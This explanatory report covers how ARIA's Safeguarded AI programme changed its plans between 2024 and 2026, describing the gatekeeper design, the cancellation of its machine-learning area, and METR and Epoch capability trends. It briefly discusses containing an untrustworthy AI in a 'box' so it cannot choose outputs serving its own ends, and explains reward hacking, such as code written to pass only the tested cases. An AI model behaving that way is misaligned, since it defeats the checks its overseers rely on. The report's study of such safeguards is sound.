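# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changed its plans as frontier AI advanced, 2024–2026

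## What was Safeguarded AI originally meant to achieve?

Safeguarded AI is a research programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds high-risk research. ARIA launched it in 2024 with £59 million to spend over four years. Work began in the middle of that year and should end in late 2027. The original plan was to let powerful AI run safety-critical systems, such as power grids, under mathematical guarantees. This was meant to persuade the main players in AI to use their strongest models only under such guarantees. ARIA has since rewritten much of the plan.

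### The agency and the people

ARIA gives each programme to a programme director, a specialist who leaves their usual work to set the goal, choose the teams and redirect them where needed. The post normally lasts three years and can be extended by two. In *Term-limited by design* (2026), ARIA traces this arrangement to ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, and argues that a fixed term forces directors to cut projects that are not working. A change of course halfway through a programme is therefore normal at ARIA and not in itself a sign of trouble.

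The first director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. He spent five years working out how mathematics could make AI trustworthy, according to the programme's current web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Nora Ammann helped him run the programme as its technical specialist from before the launch. She had earlier co-founded and led the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, according to *Nora Ammann*, published by MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. In early 2026 she became director and Dalrymple moved to an advisory role.

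Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a winner of the 2018 Turing Award, joined the programme as scientific director in August 2024. ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024) describes the job as giving scientific and strategic advice across the programme, mainly on its machine-learning and applications work. Three months earlier, Bengio had co-written *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and Skalse et al., 2024), which gave approaches like the programme's the name "guaranteed safe AI". The paper defines these approaches as having three parts: a formal safety specification, a world model and a verifier.

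### How the gatekeeper was supposed to work

ARIA sets out the aims and reasoning of each programme in a document called a programme thesis. The thesis for this programme, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), begins with the limits of testing. An evaluator can put a finite set of questions to a model and count the bad answers, or ask skilled users to try to elicit its worst behaviour, which is known as red-teaming. Either method can reveal problems, but finding none is only weak evidence that there are none, because the public will phrase things differently or use the model through software that calls it repeatedly in ways no tester tried.

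Dalrymple wanted to be able to claim that, for every starting condition in an infinite family of plausible ones, the chance of events taking an unsafe course is at most *p* per cent. A proof can establish such a claim, whereas sampling cannot. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement, and the programme aimed to do this for AI that controls cyber-physical systems, in which software controls or depends on physical processes. The centrepiece was a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI's output into use only after verification.

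The power grid is a convenient example. Supply has to match demand at every moment. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7 billion for 2022/3 in its launch announcement, *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024), so even a small improvement would be worth a lot. Suppose an AI system decides which power stations and batteries run, and when.

The work starts with a world model, an explicit mathematical description of the system and surroundings in which the AI's output will act. For the grid, this covers generators, lines, storage, demand, weather, and how each affects the others. Specially trained AI models would help write it by extracting figures from spreadsheets, engineering drawings and scientific papers and proposing additions, much as programmers propose changes to shared code. Human experts would review every change. The model also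 has to represent two kinds of uncertainty. Some unknowns, such as tomorrow's cloud cover, can be assigned probabilities. Where no probabilities are defensible, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, a guarantee has to hold whatever happens within the permitted range.

Next, the people with a stake in the grid agree on a specification, a precise statement of which behaviours are acceptable. Dalrymple gives an example that compares two versions of events, one in which the AI controller acts and one in which it does nothing, with chance falling the same way in both. In words, it reads:

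P(someone comes to harm under the AI controller who would have escaped harm had it done nothing) < 10⁻⁴

The limit of one in ten thousand applies to harm that the controller causes and excludes harm that a storm would have caused anyway. Which harm counts therefore depends on the baseline. A grid with nobody at the controls would soon fail, so for this application "doing nothing" would have to mean something like leaving the present operators in charge. Otherwise nearly any blackout would satisfy the formula, because the grid would have failed anyway.

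With the model and the specification in place, an AI trains a controller and searches for a certificate for it. A certificate is a mathematical object that shows that the controller meets the specification, and it is much easier to check than to find. One type on Dalrymple's list, the barrier certificate, gives every state of the grid a score that is never negative. The score must be at least 1 in any unsafe state and no more than 0.0001 at the start, and under this controller it must never rise on average from one moment to the next. If these conditions hold, the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.0001. Finding such a score for a neural network that runs a national grid may be extremely hard, but a simple program can check whether a given score meets the conditions.

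That program is the checker. It accepts or rejects the controller, and the designers meant to verify the checker formally as well. After a rejection, it would return an error message or a counterexample, a situation in which the controller breaks the specification, for the training process to use in its next attempt. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the certificate, so Dalrymple's diagram of the workflow allows "potentially strongly superhuman" AI for training the controller and searching for proofs. It restricts the AI that helps to write the world model and specification to roughly human level. This split makes sense because people have to read and audit the model and the specification, while the checker verifies the controller and its proof. People would make the final decision to deploy.

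Checking would continue while the controller was running. A monitor would compare incoming data with the world model and raise an alarm if the real grid began to behave in ways the model did not allow for. The main controller would also have a simpler backup, built only to return the grid to a safe state and not to save money. In the design Dalrymple describes, a fast verifier checks before each action whether the backup could still recover afterwards. For example, draining a battery to avoid starting a gas plant might save money but leave no reserve if a power line failed. If the verifier cannot confirm recovery in time, the backup takes over. The previous check has already shown that the backup can recover from the current state, so by induction a safe option is always available.

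The weak point is the world model. A proof about a mathematical model of a grid does not apply to a real grid that behaves differently, and no checker can detect an omission that the modellers also missed. Dalrymple relied on human audit and run-time monitoring to address this. He also required applications to be "known in principle" and "predictable in principle", with difficulties that came from the number of components rather than from gaps in the science. The grid meets these criteria fairly well, but many concerns about AI, such as its effect on politics, would not.

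### Three areas, each leaning on the others

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas, and Dalrymple gave each of them a sceptic to refute.

The tooling area, which he called "scaffolding", was his answer to sceptics who think nobody can formally specify what safety means in the real world. It would produce a common language for world models, specifications and certificates, a database to store them, the checker, and an interface that experts without mathematical training could use. Models from different fields had to fit together, since a lockdown in an epidemic model changes electricity demand in a grid model. ARIA's first funding call, worth £3.5 million, was for the theory behind this language. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 funded theory projects, many in category theory and probability. Together they were to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages.

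The machine-learning area was meant to address a second doubt, that an AI which provably meets its specification could never compete with an ordinary one. It would train the AI systems that write models, find certificates and produce controllers, and ARIA set aside £18 million of the budget for one non-profit body to do this. The applications area was meant to address a third doubt, that even a competitive and provably safe system would find no users because the economy would adopt mainstream AI. Two to four full teams would each take one field, aiming to get an organisation to use the result in production. Besides the grid, Dalrymple's candidates included supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks. Mastering any chosen field had to be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and there had to be an existing method for comparison.

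These areas depended on one another. The machine-learning area needed the tooling area's language to write models in and its checker to train against. The tools were designed for AI to use, and without capable AI, experts would have to build models and proofs largely by hand. Application teams needed both the tools and the AI, and they supplied the benchmarks ARIA would use to judge the machine-learning work. To get started despite this mutual dependence, ARIA planned a first round of part-time applications projects in which teams would draft models by hand before any tools existed.

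The areas also had different rules on secrecy. Tooling would be open source, because Dalrymple hoped it would become the basis of a worldwide system in which rivals check one another's certificates for compliance with agreed norms. The machine-learning work would be done under tight security, since its techniques could also help people misuse AI. Applications teams could keep their products proprietary.

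Dalrymple wrote that success in any one area would make the programme valuable, and that success in all three would show a workable path to safe transformative AI. The claim about a single area is more plausible for the tools, which other researchers could use whatever happened in the rest of the programme, than for the applications, which needed everything else to work first.

### From a better grid to an agreement on AI

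Saving money on electricity was meant to show that quantitative safety guarantees were practical. Dalrymple thought that most people in the field considered such guarantees either impossible or too slow and unprofitable compared with directly using frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day), and that a convincing demonstration would change their minds. He argued that if scientists came to agree that the route with guarantees would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way, rival developers could rationally agree to take it together. Meanwhile, AI inside gatekeepers would help defend society against any "rogue AI" until it was safe to lift the restrictions.

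He backed this with a simple two-player game. Each player either uses advanced AI only with guarantees or carries on as usual. The careful route yields just a fraction α₀ of the normal return for *T* years, after which the full return flows. Dalrymple discounts future income at 5.33% a year, the American central bank's interest rate at the time, so the careful route retains this share of the total value:

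α = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ) × α₀, where γ = 1/1.0533

For a successful programme, he assumed a wait of ten years and an interim return of about 17%, which gives a share of 66%. He put the prevailing perception at 30 years and 3%, which gives 23% by the same formula, and the perception he hoped to create at 13 years and 6%, which gives 54%. Almost all of the increase from 23% to 54% comes from the shorter wait. Doubling the interim return to 6% while leaving the wait at 30 years raises the share only to 26%, so the case for agreement rested mainly on time, despite the talk of economic value.

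In Dalrymple's analysis, the prevailing perception produces a deadlock, in which neither player wants to cooperate. The other two points produce a stag hunt, in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the other does too. But a stag hunt has a second stable outcome, in which both race ahead because each expects the other to. A successful programme could therefore make agreement reasonable without bringing it about. The players would also have to share Dalrymple's worries, because his sensitivity analysis shows that if the chance of an accident with ordinary AI is low enough, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by abandoning cooperation. The model is also a crude simplification, since it uses two players with identical payoffs to represent several companies and at least two governments.

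### The first revisions

Dalrymple published version 1.0 of the thesis in February 2024 and started to amend it within months. In version 1.1, subtitled "constructing guaranteed safety", he reported that ARIA had moved the call for applications teams from last to second, after the theory call, so that users' needs could shape the tools early on. He also reported that he was still deciding how to organise the machine-learning area.

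Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), which ARIA filed as V1.2 in August 2024 although the document is still labelled v1.1 inside, comes with a longer list of changes. It restructures the machine-learning area to suit a single large award. It also moves the work on how affected groups should set acceptable risks from that area to the tooling area, where two to four teams of social scientists would carry it out in the open. A new section on international cooperation includes plans for joint workshops, research visits and information-sharing arrangements.

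The most important revision changed what counts as a guarantee. Version 1.1 required a proven upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification. The later text, which also forms the accessible edition of Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), allows estimates that are only asymptotically correct, provided that they come with an adversarial search for the worst case. An asymptotically correct method gets arbitrarily close to the true value if it runs for long enough, but it may not show how far off it is when it stops. That is a real loss for a grid operator who wants to know today's risk of a blackout. Dalrymple explained that the programme would pursue the weaker kind of certificate in parallel because it was uncertain whether AI could find the proofs.

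Other edits were unannounced. Version 1.1 described channelling AI's potential "not only responsibly, but legibly and verifiably so", and the later text keeps only "responsibly". The subtitle changed from "constructing guaranteed safety" to "Constructing safety by design", but this is weak evidence of a retreat. The new subtitle may belong to the accessible edition and not to a new version, the list of changes omits it, and the aim of "quantitative safety guarantees" remains in the body. The wider definition of a certificate is much better evidence that Dalrymple had lowered the standard.

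### Later changes, by date

The numbering of the areas differs between documents. In the 2024 documents, TA1 is tooling, TA2 is machine learning and TA3 is applications. In version 2 of the thesis, from May 2026, TA1 is still tooling, but TA2 is applications and there is no TA3.

- **28 November 2025:** ARIA announced the end of the machine-learning area and a wider toolkit, in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).
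- **Early 2026:** ARIA dropped its planned second call for cyber-physical applications and turned the applications area towards cybersecurity.
- **Early 2026:** Ammann succeeded Dalrymple as programme director.
- **May 2026:** ARIA published version 2 of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*.
- **20 May 2026:** ARIA issued a call for cybersecurity proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026).
- **Later in 2026:** ARIA announced £22 million for eight cybersecurity projects.

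## Why was the machine-learning part cancelled?

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area in 2025 because David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, had come to expect that ordinary frontier models would soon provide most of what it was meant to build. The area would have taken £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, and ARIA had not yet chosen anyone to run it.

### What the area was to build

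The original plan already relied on frontier models, and nobody proposed to build a rival to them from scratch. Dalrymple wanted to create every AI component of the gatekeeper by "forking" a frontier model, which means copying the model and fine-tuning each copy (training it further) for a particular job. In 2025 ARIA gave up the adapted copies, and the programme now uses whatever models the leading companies release.

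In its first call for proposals, in April 2025, ARIA gave the future team four objectives. One was to develop AI for world-modelling, which means turning human knowledge into explicit mathematics with stated uncertainties, so that experts can audit it and predict the effects of an intervention.

Another, which ARIA called coherent reasoning, was about drawing correct conclusions from such a model fast enough to be useful. Suppose a grid has 1,000 components, each either working or broken, and an operator wants to know which faults best explain strange meter readings. In the worst case, an exact answer means adding up the probabilities of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰¹, which no computer can do. ARIA suggested amortised inference as one way round this. A neural network trains on many cases generated from the world model, so the heavy computation happens once and the network can answer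 later questions very quickly. The answers are approximate, but the training pushes them towards agreement with the model. ARIA contrasted this with "purely end-to-end approaches", which have no explicit constraint to keep their answers coherent.

The team was also meant to build AI that assesses whether a proposed action is safe, either by searching for a certificate or by estimating the chance of a violation and rejecting the action if that chance is above a threshold. It was also meant to train the controllers, with guarantees covering a fixed period of operation. In Dalrymple's design, engineers would make a controller by shrinking a copy of a frontier model, for example by pruning connections or training a smaller network to imitate it, until it was small enough for the proof search to work.

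ARIA expected the most capable AI in this arrangement to be unsafe to deploy directly. It would work inside a secure "box" and release only solutions with certificates showing that they were unique as well as correct. If a thousand grid schedules met the specification, an untrustworthy AI could pick the one that suited its own ends. Dalrymple explained in a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *Alignment with Awakening*, that when only one solution qualifies, the AI can only supply it or withhold it.

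### The planned organisation

ARIA wanted a single organisation to do all this. Its *Request for EOI TA2* (2024) proposed funding several groups for about four months to plan such an organisation, then picking one to carry out the research.

The winner had to be a non-profit based in Britain. ARIA ruled out for-profit companies and universities because it did not expect them to meet its standards of governance and security, though either could set up an affiliated non-profit with a separate board. That board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about developing, deploying and releasing the technology served humanity at large. Applicants had to explain how they would make the non-profit status hard to undo and keep the inventions from passing to another owner in a restructuring. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, equal to a fifth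 of ARIA's award.

Staff would work in a secure environment, with measures to prevent leaks of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and most of their concrete ideas for algorithms. ARIA expected the organisation to protect most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets, according to the *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*. ARIA wanted secrecy because a method for making AI reliably meet any specification would also make it meet a harmful one.

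In the final application, ARIA allowed up to 40 pages for nine questions about the organisation, but only up to ten for five technical questions.

### How ARIA stopped the competition

The first phase opened on 2 April 2025 and closed on 30 April. ARIA offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time people, to spend three and a half months writing a full proposal. The second phase, for the £18 million, opened on 25 June with a deadline of 1 October. Teams without a first-phase grant could also apply. ARIA planned to hold interviews in November and make its choice by December, with work to start in early 2026.

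ARIA never made the award. In an interview that ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple recalled telling Nora Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer, Ant Rowstron, that they would more likely than not select no team, because a dedicated team seemed worth much less than when the programme began. Rowstron answered, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that they could stop so late in the process, and he quickly agreed, as did Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive.

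Dalrymple did not date the conversation, but he described it as "so close to applications closing". That suggests the last weeks of September, about two months before the public announcement. If so, ARIA stopped before it had all the final bids, and he cannot have based his forecast of no winner on reading them.

ARIA had warned applicants that it might make no award if no team inspired enough confidence. But the reason Dalrymple gave for the cancellation was that the work had lost value, which would have counted against even an excellent team.

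The timing was partly due to chance. Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had exceeded his expectations, but about seven of those months had already passed when ARIA opened the second phase, so he could have made much of the same case in June. The difference in the autumn was that a colleague asked whether they could simply stop. ARIA treats such decisions as a strength, and its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* describes "bold revisions" that keep its AI programmes in step with the technology. The decision was a setback for any applicant who had spent the summer on a 50-page proposal without a first-phase grant.

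### Would the capabilities arrive anyway?

Dalrymple's case for stopping is that general models will soon have many of the capabilities the programme needs. He argues that a team paid to develop those capabilities would therefore add little, and that ARIA would do more good by spending the £18 million on tools for the models to use.

He said only "many", and the forecast looks better for some of the four objectives than for others, with writing code and proofs the strongest case. By May 2026, Ammann could cite a general model that had rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself. Dalrymple told The Cognitive Revolution that the usual method was now to put an AI in a container with coding tools and have it produce software along with proofs that the software meets set criteria. HASH, a start-up that ARIA funds to work on pharmaceutical supply chains, describes fine-tuning as "originally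 (but no longer)" thought necessary for using the programme's mathematical tools. But HASH is repeating ARIA's reasoning and offers no test of it.

World-modelling is harder to judge, because an AI model can write plausible equations and still be badly wrong about how far to trust them. The programme needs calibrated estimates, meaning that ranges given with 95% confidence should contain the true value about 95% of the time. In late 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported on a test of almost exactly this skill. An AI agent receives a sample of an unknown material, a simulator of heat flowing through it and the results of one heating experiment. It can design four more experiments, then must estimate three physical properties with 95% intervals and predict a measurement it isn't allowed to make. In some cases the simulator is wrong and the agent isn't told, for instance because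 the real sample contains a glued joint or loses heat through its sides. When the simulator was missing real physics, only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models were reliable only at their highest reasoning setting.

This result supports Dalrymple, since the models are general-purpose and the task tests the weak point of his original design, that the world model might omit something important. But it came about a year after the cancellation, and the problem had three unknowns, while a national grid has thousands. Dalrymple's design also required much greater confidence. A 95% interval may miss one time in 20, but his example specification for a controller allowed harm less than once in 10,000, a limit 500 times lower. To confirm that limit by testing alone, with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about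 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Nobody has shown that general models are calibrated to that degree, though a dedicated team might well have failed to achieve it too.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning team, but someone still has to train the controllers and their certificates. In the programme's new thesis, Ammann concedes that a conventional proof may not be possible for a neural network running a power grid. She hopes to use neural certificates instead, where the score that establishes safety is itself a trained network.

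The method has changed. Under the 2024 plan, specialists would have reworked a frontier model until it became a controller. In the version Dalrymple described in 2026, the frontier model stays as it is and develops small neural networks that each do one thing, and the checker verifies those networks. In theory this is an improvement, because a small network is far easier to verify than a shrunken copy of a frontier model, and nobody needs the frontier model's weights. The same approach could work for coherent reasoning, because a general model doesn't have to be coherent itself to write and run the code that trains an inference network.

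It is still unknown whether this works for a grid. Dalrymple said in the same interview that the world-modelling side of the programme was "all theory for now", with useful tools expected at the end of 2027. Until the language and the checker exist, nobody can test whether a general model can use them. His forecast has held up well for software, where the programme now concentrates, but it is still untested for the physical systems that the machine-learning area was created to serve.

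### Could a dedicated team have added much?

ARIA's own timetable made it unlikely that a specialist team would have trained models in these skills before general models acquired them. The machine-learning grant would have run from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027. The theorists were due to hand over the full definition of the modelling language in September 2026, and the software teams were due to finish in August or September 2027. The machine-learning team would therefore have spent its first eight months preparing models for an unfinished language, and would have had the completed software for only about the last four. Prototypes would have helped, but most of the time for specialised training would have passed before the team had anything stable to train on. The timetable is arguably a better reason for cancelling than the one Dalrymple gave, because it would have applied even if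 AI had advanced slowly.

Fine-tuned copies also go out of date quickly. When a better general model appears, the team has to repeat its work on the new one or accept that the old copy may fall behind. The team also needs access to a frontier model before it can fork it. ARIA hoped that a leading AI company might set up the non-profit, which could have provided that access. Without such a partner, a team would probably have had to start from a weaker model with public weights.

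On the other hand, AI companies mostly train their models for what their customers want. They have good commercial reasons to improve coding, but much weaker ones to work on, for example, probability estimates that stay consistent with an explicit model of a power grid. Any shortfall in the general models would probably be in areas like this, and a small specialist team could have concentrated on them. Dalrymple did not say in the November interview whether he had considered a smaller grant for only those areas.

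ARIA asked applicants to propose a measure of success for each objective, record how well off-the-shelf tools already did on it, and predict two years of progress, allowing for general improvements in AI. Comparing those predictions with the gains expected from general progress alone would have given an estimate of what a team could add. Dalrymple cited no such figures when he explained the decision, so the claim that a team would add little rests on his judgement of the trend.

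### Why the tools looked like a better buy

The best argument for moving the money is that fast AI progress, which reduced the value of the machine-learning area, should increase the value of the tooling area. A specialised model has to compete with the next general model, but a good proof checker becomes more useful as the models that use it improve.

Dalrymple also hoped that the leading companies would do much of the training at their own expense. They need new and difficult tasks for their models, and ARIA could publish its tools and worked examples for them to use. Proof checkers are useful for training because they are hard to cheat. A model rewarded for passing a set of software tests may learn to "reward hack", for example by writing code that handles only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case. If companies trained their models on ARIA's tools, the next models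 would be better at using them, and ARIA would gain some of the specialised skill it had planned to buy.

ARIA had originally offered £14.2 million for the programme's software and user interfaces, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2025), so the extra £18 million for tooling was more than the original budget. Neither Dalrymple nor Ammann has published an estimate of what the extra money would achieve in tooling compared with machine learning. In its introduction to the November interview, ARIA called the new use "more catalytic", which is a reasonable hope but hard to check.

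If general AI models will soon write proofs and code by default, they might also build the proof tools by default, which would weaken the case for ARIA funding those tools. There are still two decent reasons for public funding. A shared language for models from many fields needs agreement on its design, and no single company has much reason to pay for that. People also have to trust the checker, so it should be open to public inspection. Neither reason guarantees that anyone will adopt ARIA's tools. Developers already have Lean, an established system for writing and checking proofs, and ARIA's team now plans to make its own software work with it.

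The transfer left two practical gaps. As the main user of the new software, the machine-learning team was supposed to approve its requirements in May 2026. The team was also supposed to take over maintaining the code in autumn 2027. Ammann lists maintenance after the programme ends among the questions she still has to answer.

### What ARIA lost with the organisation

Dalrymple's argument addresses the ten pages of technical questions but barely covers the 40 pages on governance. Faster AI progress might supply the skills ARIA wanted, but it does not create a non-profit with a duty to humanity and the power to refuse a release.

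In 2024, Dalrymple considered the area's results dangerous enough to keep even the ideas secret. By November 2025, he hoped the leading companies would use ARIA's open-source tools to improve their models' formal reasoning. The two positions are compatible if companies will develop the capability anyway, since secrecy does little good once several of them have discovered the same ideas. ARIA later wrote that rapid progress had refuted the hypothesis that high-risk AI with both civilian and harmful uses "might not be made openly available". A secure facility is much less useful when the public can already use models as powerful as the one inside.

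That reasoning is a better justification for giving up secrecy than for giving up the organisation. The companies that now supply the programme's AI decide what to train, whom to serve and when to withdraw a model. ARIA's planned non-profit would have depended on them for its starting models, but it would have owned the adapted versions and answered to its own board for their use. The programme had also asked social scientists to look for weaknesses in how the non-profit would make its release decisions, but without the non-profit there are no such decisions to examine.

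By relying on commercial models, the programme also lost some technical control. It can still choose a weaker model to help write world models and specifications, as the 2024 design required, but it cannot control how the developer trained that model. The checker cannot detect what a world model leaves out, so the programme still depends on human reviewers, and on the honesty of the AI that helps them, to catch omissions. Ammann acknowledges this in the new thesis, writing that how much the programme can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are".

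## Did AI really advance faster than the programme expected?

AI advanced faster than the programme had planned for, at least in writing code and proofs. How much faster is harder to establish, because when David Dalrymple and Nora Ammann explained the change of plan, they gave no figure for what they had expected.

### What the leaders had expected

Dalrymple based his claim partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. He told ARIA in November 2025 that the last four or five frontier models had "quantitatively exceeded expectations". Ammann repeated the point in the 2026 thesis and linked to METR's results and an index from the research group Epoch AI. Both sources track how fast models improved, but readers have to rely on the leaders' recollection for what anyone at ARIA thought in 2024.

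ARIA's spending is indirect evidence of what the programme expected. In June 2025 the agency was still inviting bids for machine-learning work that would run until the end of 2027. That made most sense if its leaders thought general models would still lack the necessary skills for much of that time. By about late September, Dalrymple no longer thought so. METR had published its first trend in March 2025, before either phase of the competition opened, so the summer's results could justify his change of mind only if the new models exceeded that trend.

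### How to read a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures how long humans take to do the tasks that a model can complete with a given success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it to express AI capabilities in human terms, which ordinary test scores do badly.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

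P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β were 1, for example, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon, but would reach 99% only on tasks about a hundredth as long.

METR first estimated the time horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at about 2 hours 17 minutes. This means GPT-5 was expected to succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert that long. GPT-5 itself would probably have worked for much less time, since AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. Its success rate varied between tasks of similar length. Among tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed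 on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

A 50% success rate is quite good for proof search, even in a programme about safety, because the checker rejects bad proofs and the model can try again. If attempts were independent, six tries at even odds would produce at least one success 98% of the time. The real gain is smaller, because GPT-5 failed some tasks on every attempt and retrying would not have helped with those.

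### The trend at each decision

The best available models at each stage of the programme had these 50% horizons. METR invented the measure in 2025, so the 2024 figures are retrospective. METR also changed its task set in January 2026, which altered the estimates for older models.

| Date | Best model with an estimate | Original tasks | Revised tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, first thesis | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
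| Late September 2025, probable decision | GPT-5 | 2.3 hours | 3.6 hours |
| 28 November 2025, announcement | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2.9 hours | not re-estimated until February 2026 |
| January 2026, revised method | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | no estimate | about a working week, on a newer set of tasks |

In its original paper, METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in that paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 56 minutes in February 2025. Extending the trend from that point gives a rough test of Dalrymple's claim. Five leading models released between April and November (o3, Claude Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) all had horizons above the extended trend, by roughly 15% to 45%.

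That supports him on the direction, but the margin is modest and the estimates are imprecise. METR's 95% interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes. METR tested all five models on largely the same tasks, so a quirk in those tasks could have raised all their scores.

Others looking at the same data were less impressed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, against 185 in 2024 and 210 historically. Greenblatt called progress somewhat faster than before, but not much faster. Even so, doubling every 135 days means growth of about 6.5 times in a year, compared with 3.3 times for doubling every 210 days. In its January update, METR (2026) described the growth it had measured during 2025 as consistent with historical trends.

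Stronger evidence came after ARIA had made its decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 four days before the announcement, and in December METR estimated the model's time horizon at 4.8 hours, about twice what the seven-month trend implied.

METR's January revision then made the earlier growth look steeper. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The time horizon estimate for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for GPT-5 rose by 55%, so the estimated increase between the two models went from 16-fold to 59-fold. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Ammann cites this revised version, so the evidence in the 2026 thesis is stronger than what Dalrymple had when he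 stopped the competition.

By late 2026, AI was far ahead of the old trend, in which the length of tasks it could complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubled every seven months. That trend would have raised the length from 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to only about seven and a half hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes the results of the newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It reports that GPT-6 Astra completed tasks of about a working week and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months.

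The exact length is uncertain because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the previous set as nearly saturated, meaning it had too few tasks that the best models could not do. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours on that set were unreliable.

Statistical checks suggest that METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons are growing is more reliable than its estimate of any one model's horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to include uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

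Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between two and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Much of the early growth after the launch, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, was in this easier range, unlike the growth since early 2025.

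### The Epoch index and MirrorCode

The other measure Ammann cites, the Epoch Capabilities Index, is Epoch AI's way round a common problem with AI tests. Once the best models score close to 100%, a test can no longer separate them, and newer tests are often too hard for older models. Epoch combines many tests into one scale by estimating a difficulty for each test and a capability for each model:

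expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can compare two models even if they have no tests in common. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

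Epoch found that the top score began to rise nearly twice as fast from about April 2024. Dalrymple had published the first thesis that February. Anyone planning a four-year programme then from the recent trend would have underestimated how fast AI would advance. This is good support for the leaders' account, even without a written forecast to compare it with.

MirrorCode, which Epoch introduced in April 2026, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program. Ammann's example of the 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit comes from MirrorCode. Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt the toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers two to 17 weeks, or 80 to 680 hours at 40 hours a week.

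METR estimated the same model's horizon at only about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The two results are compatible, because a model with a 12-hour horizon will still complete some much longer tasks. Rebuilding a program also suits AI unusually well, since the original program determines the correct output. Engineers verifying software have something similar in a written specification, but those modelling a power grid have to decide for themselves what to include.

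### Proofs about programs, and proofs in mathematics

The programme needed AI that could write proofs a computer could verify, an ability that neither METR nor Epoch set out to measure. The closest test appeared in September 2025, just as ARIA was making its decision. Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues assembled 12,504 formal specifications and asked off-the-shelf models to write programs that provably met them. They called this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where people accept AI-written code without checking it closely.

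ARIA quotes the results in its 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals. Models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny is a programming language with an automatic solver that fills in much of the proof, and Verus works similarly for programs written in the language Rust. In Lean, the model usually has to supply far more of the proof.

These scores were promising but uneven. Models did worst in Lean, which ARIA now wants its own software to work with. On the easier task of taking a finished Dafny program and adding only the hints the solver needed, the best score had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year. Dalrymple's forecast that the skills would "come online soon" was therefore reasonable for proofs, but it depended on models improving similarly in the harder languages.

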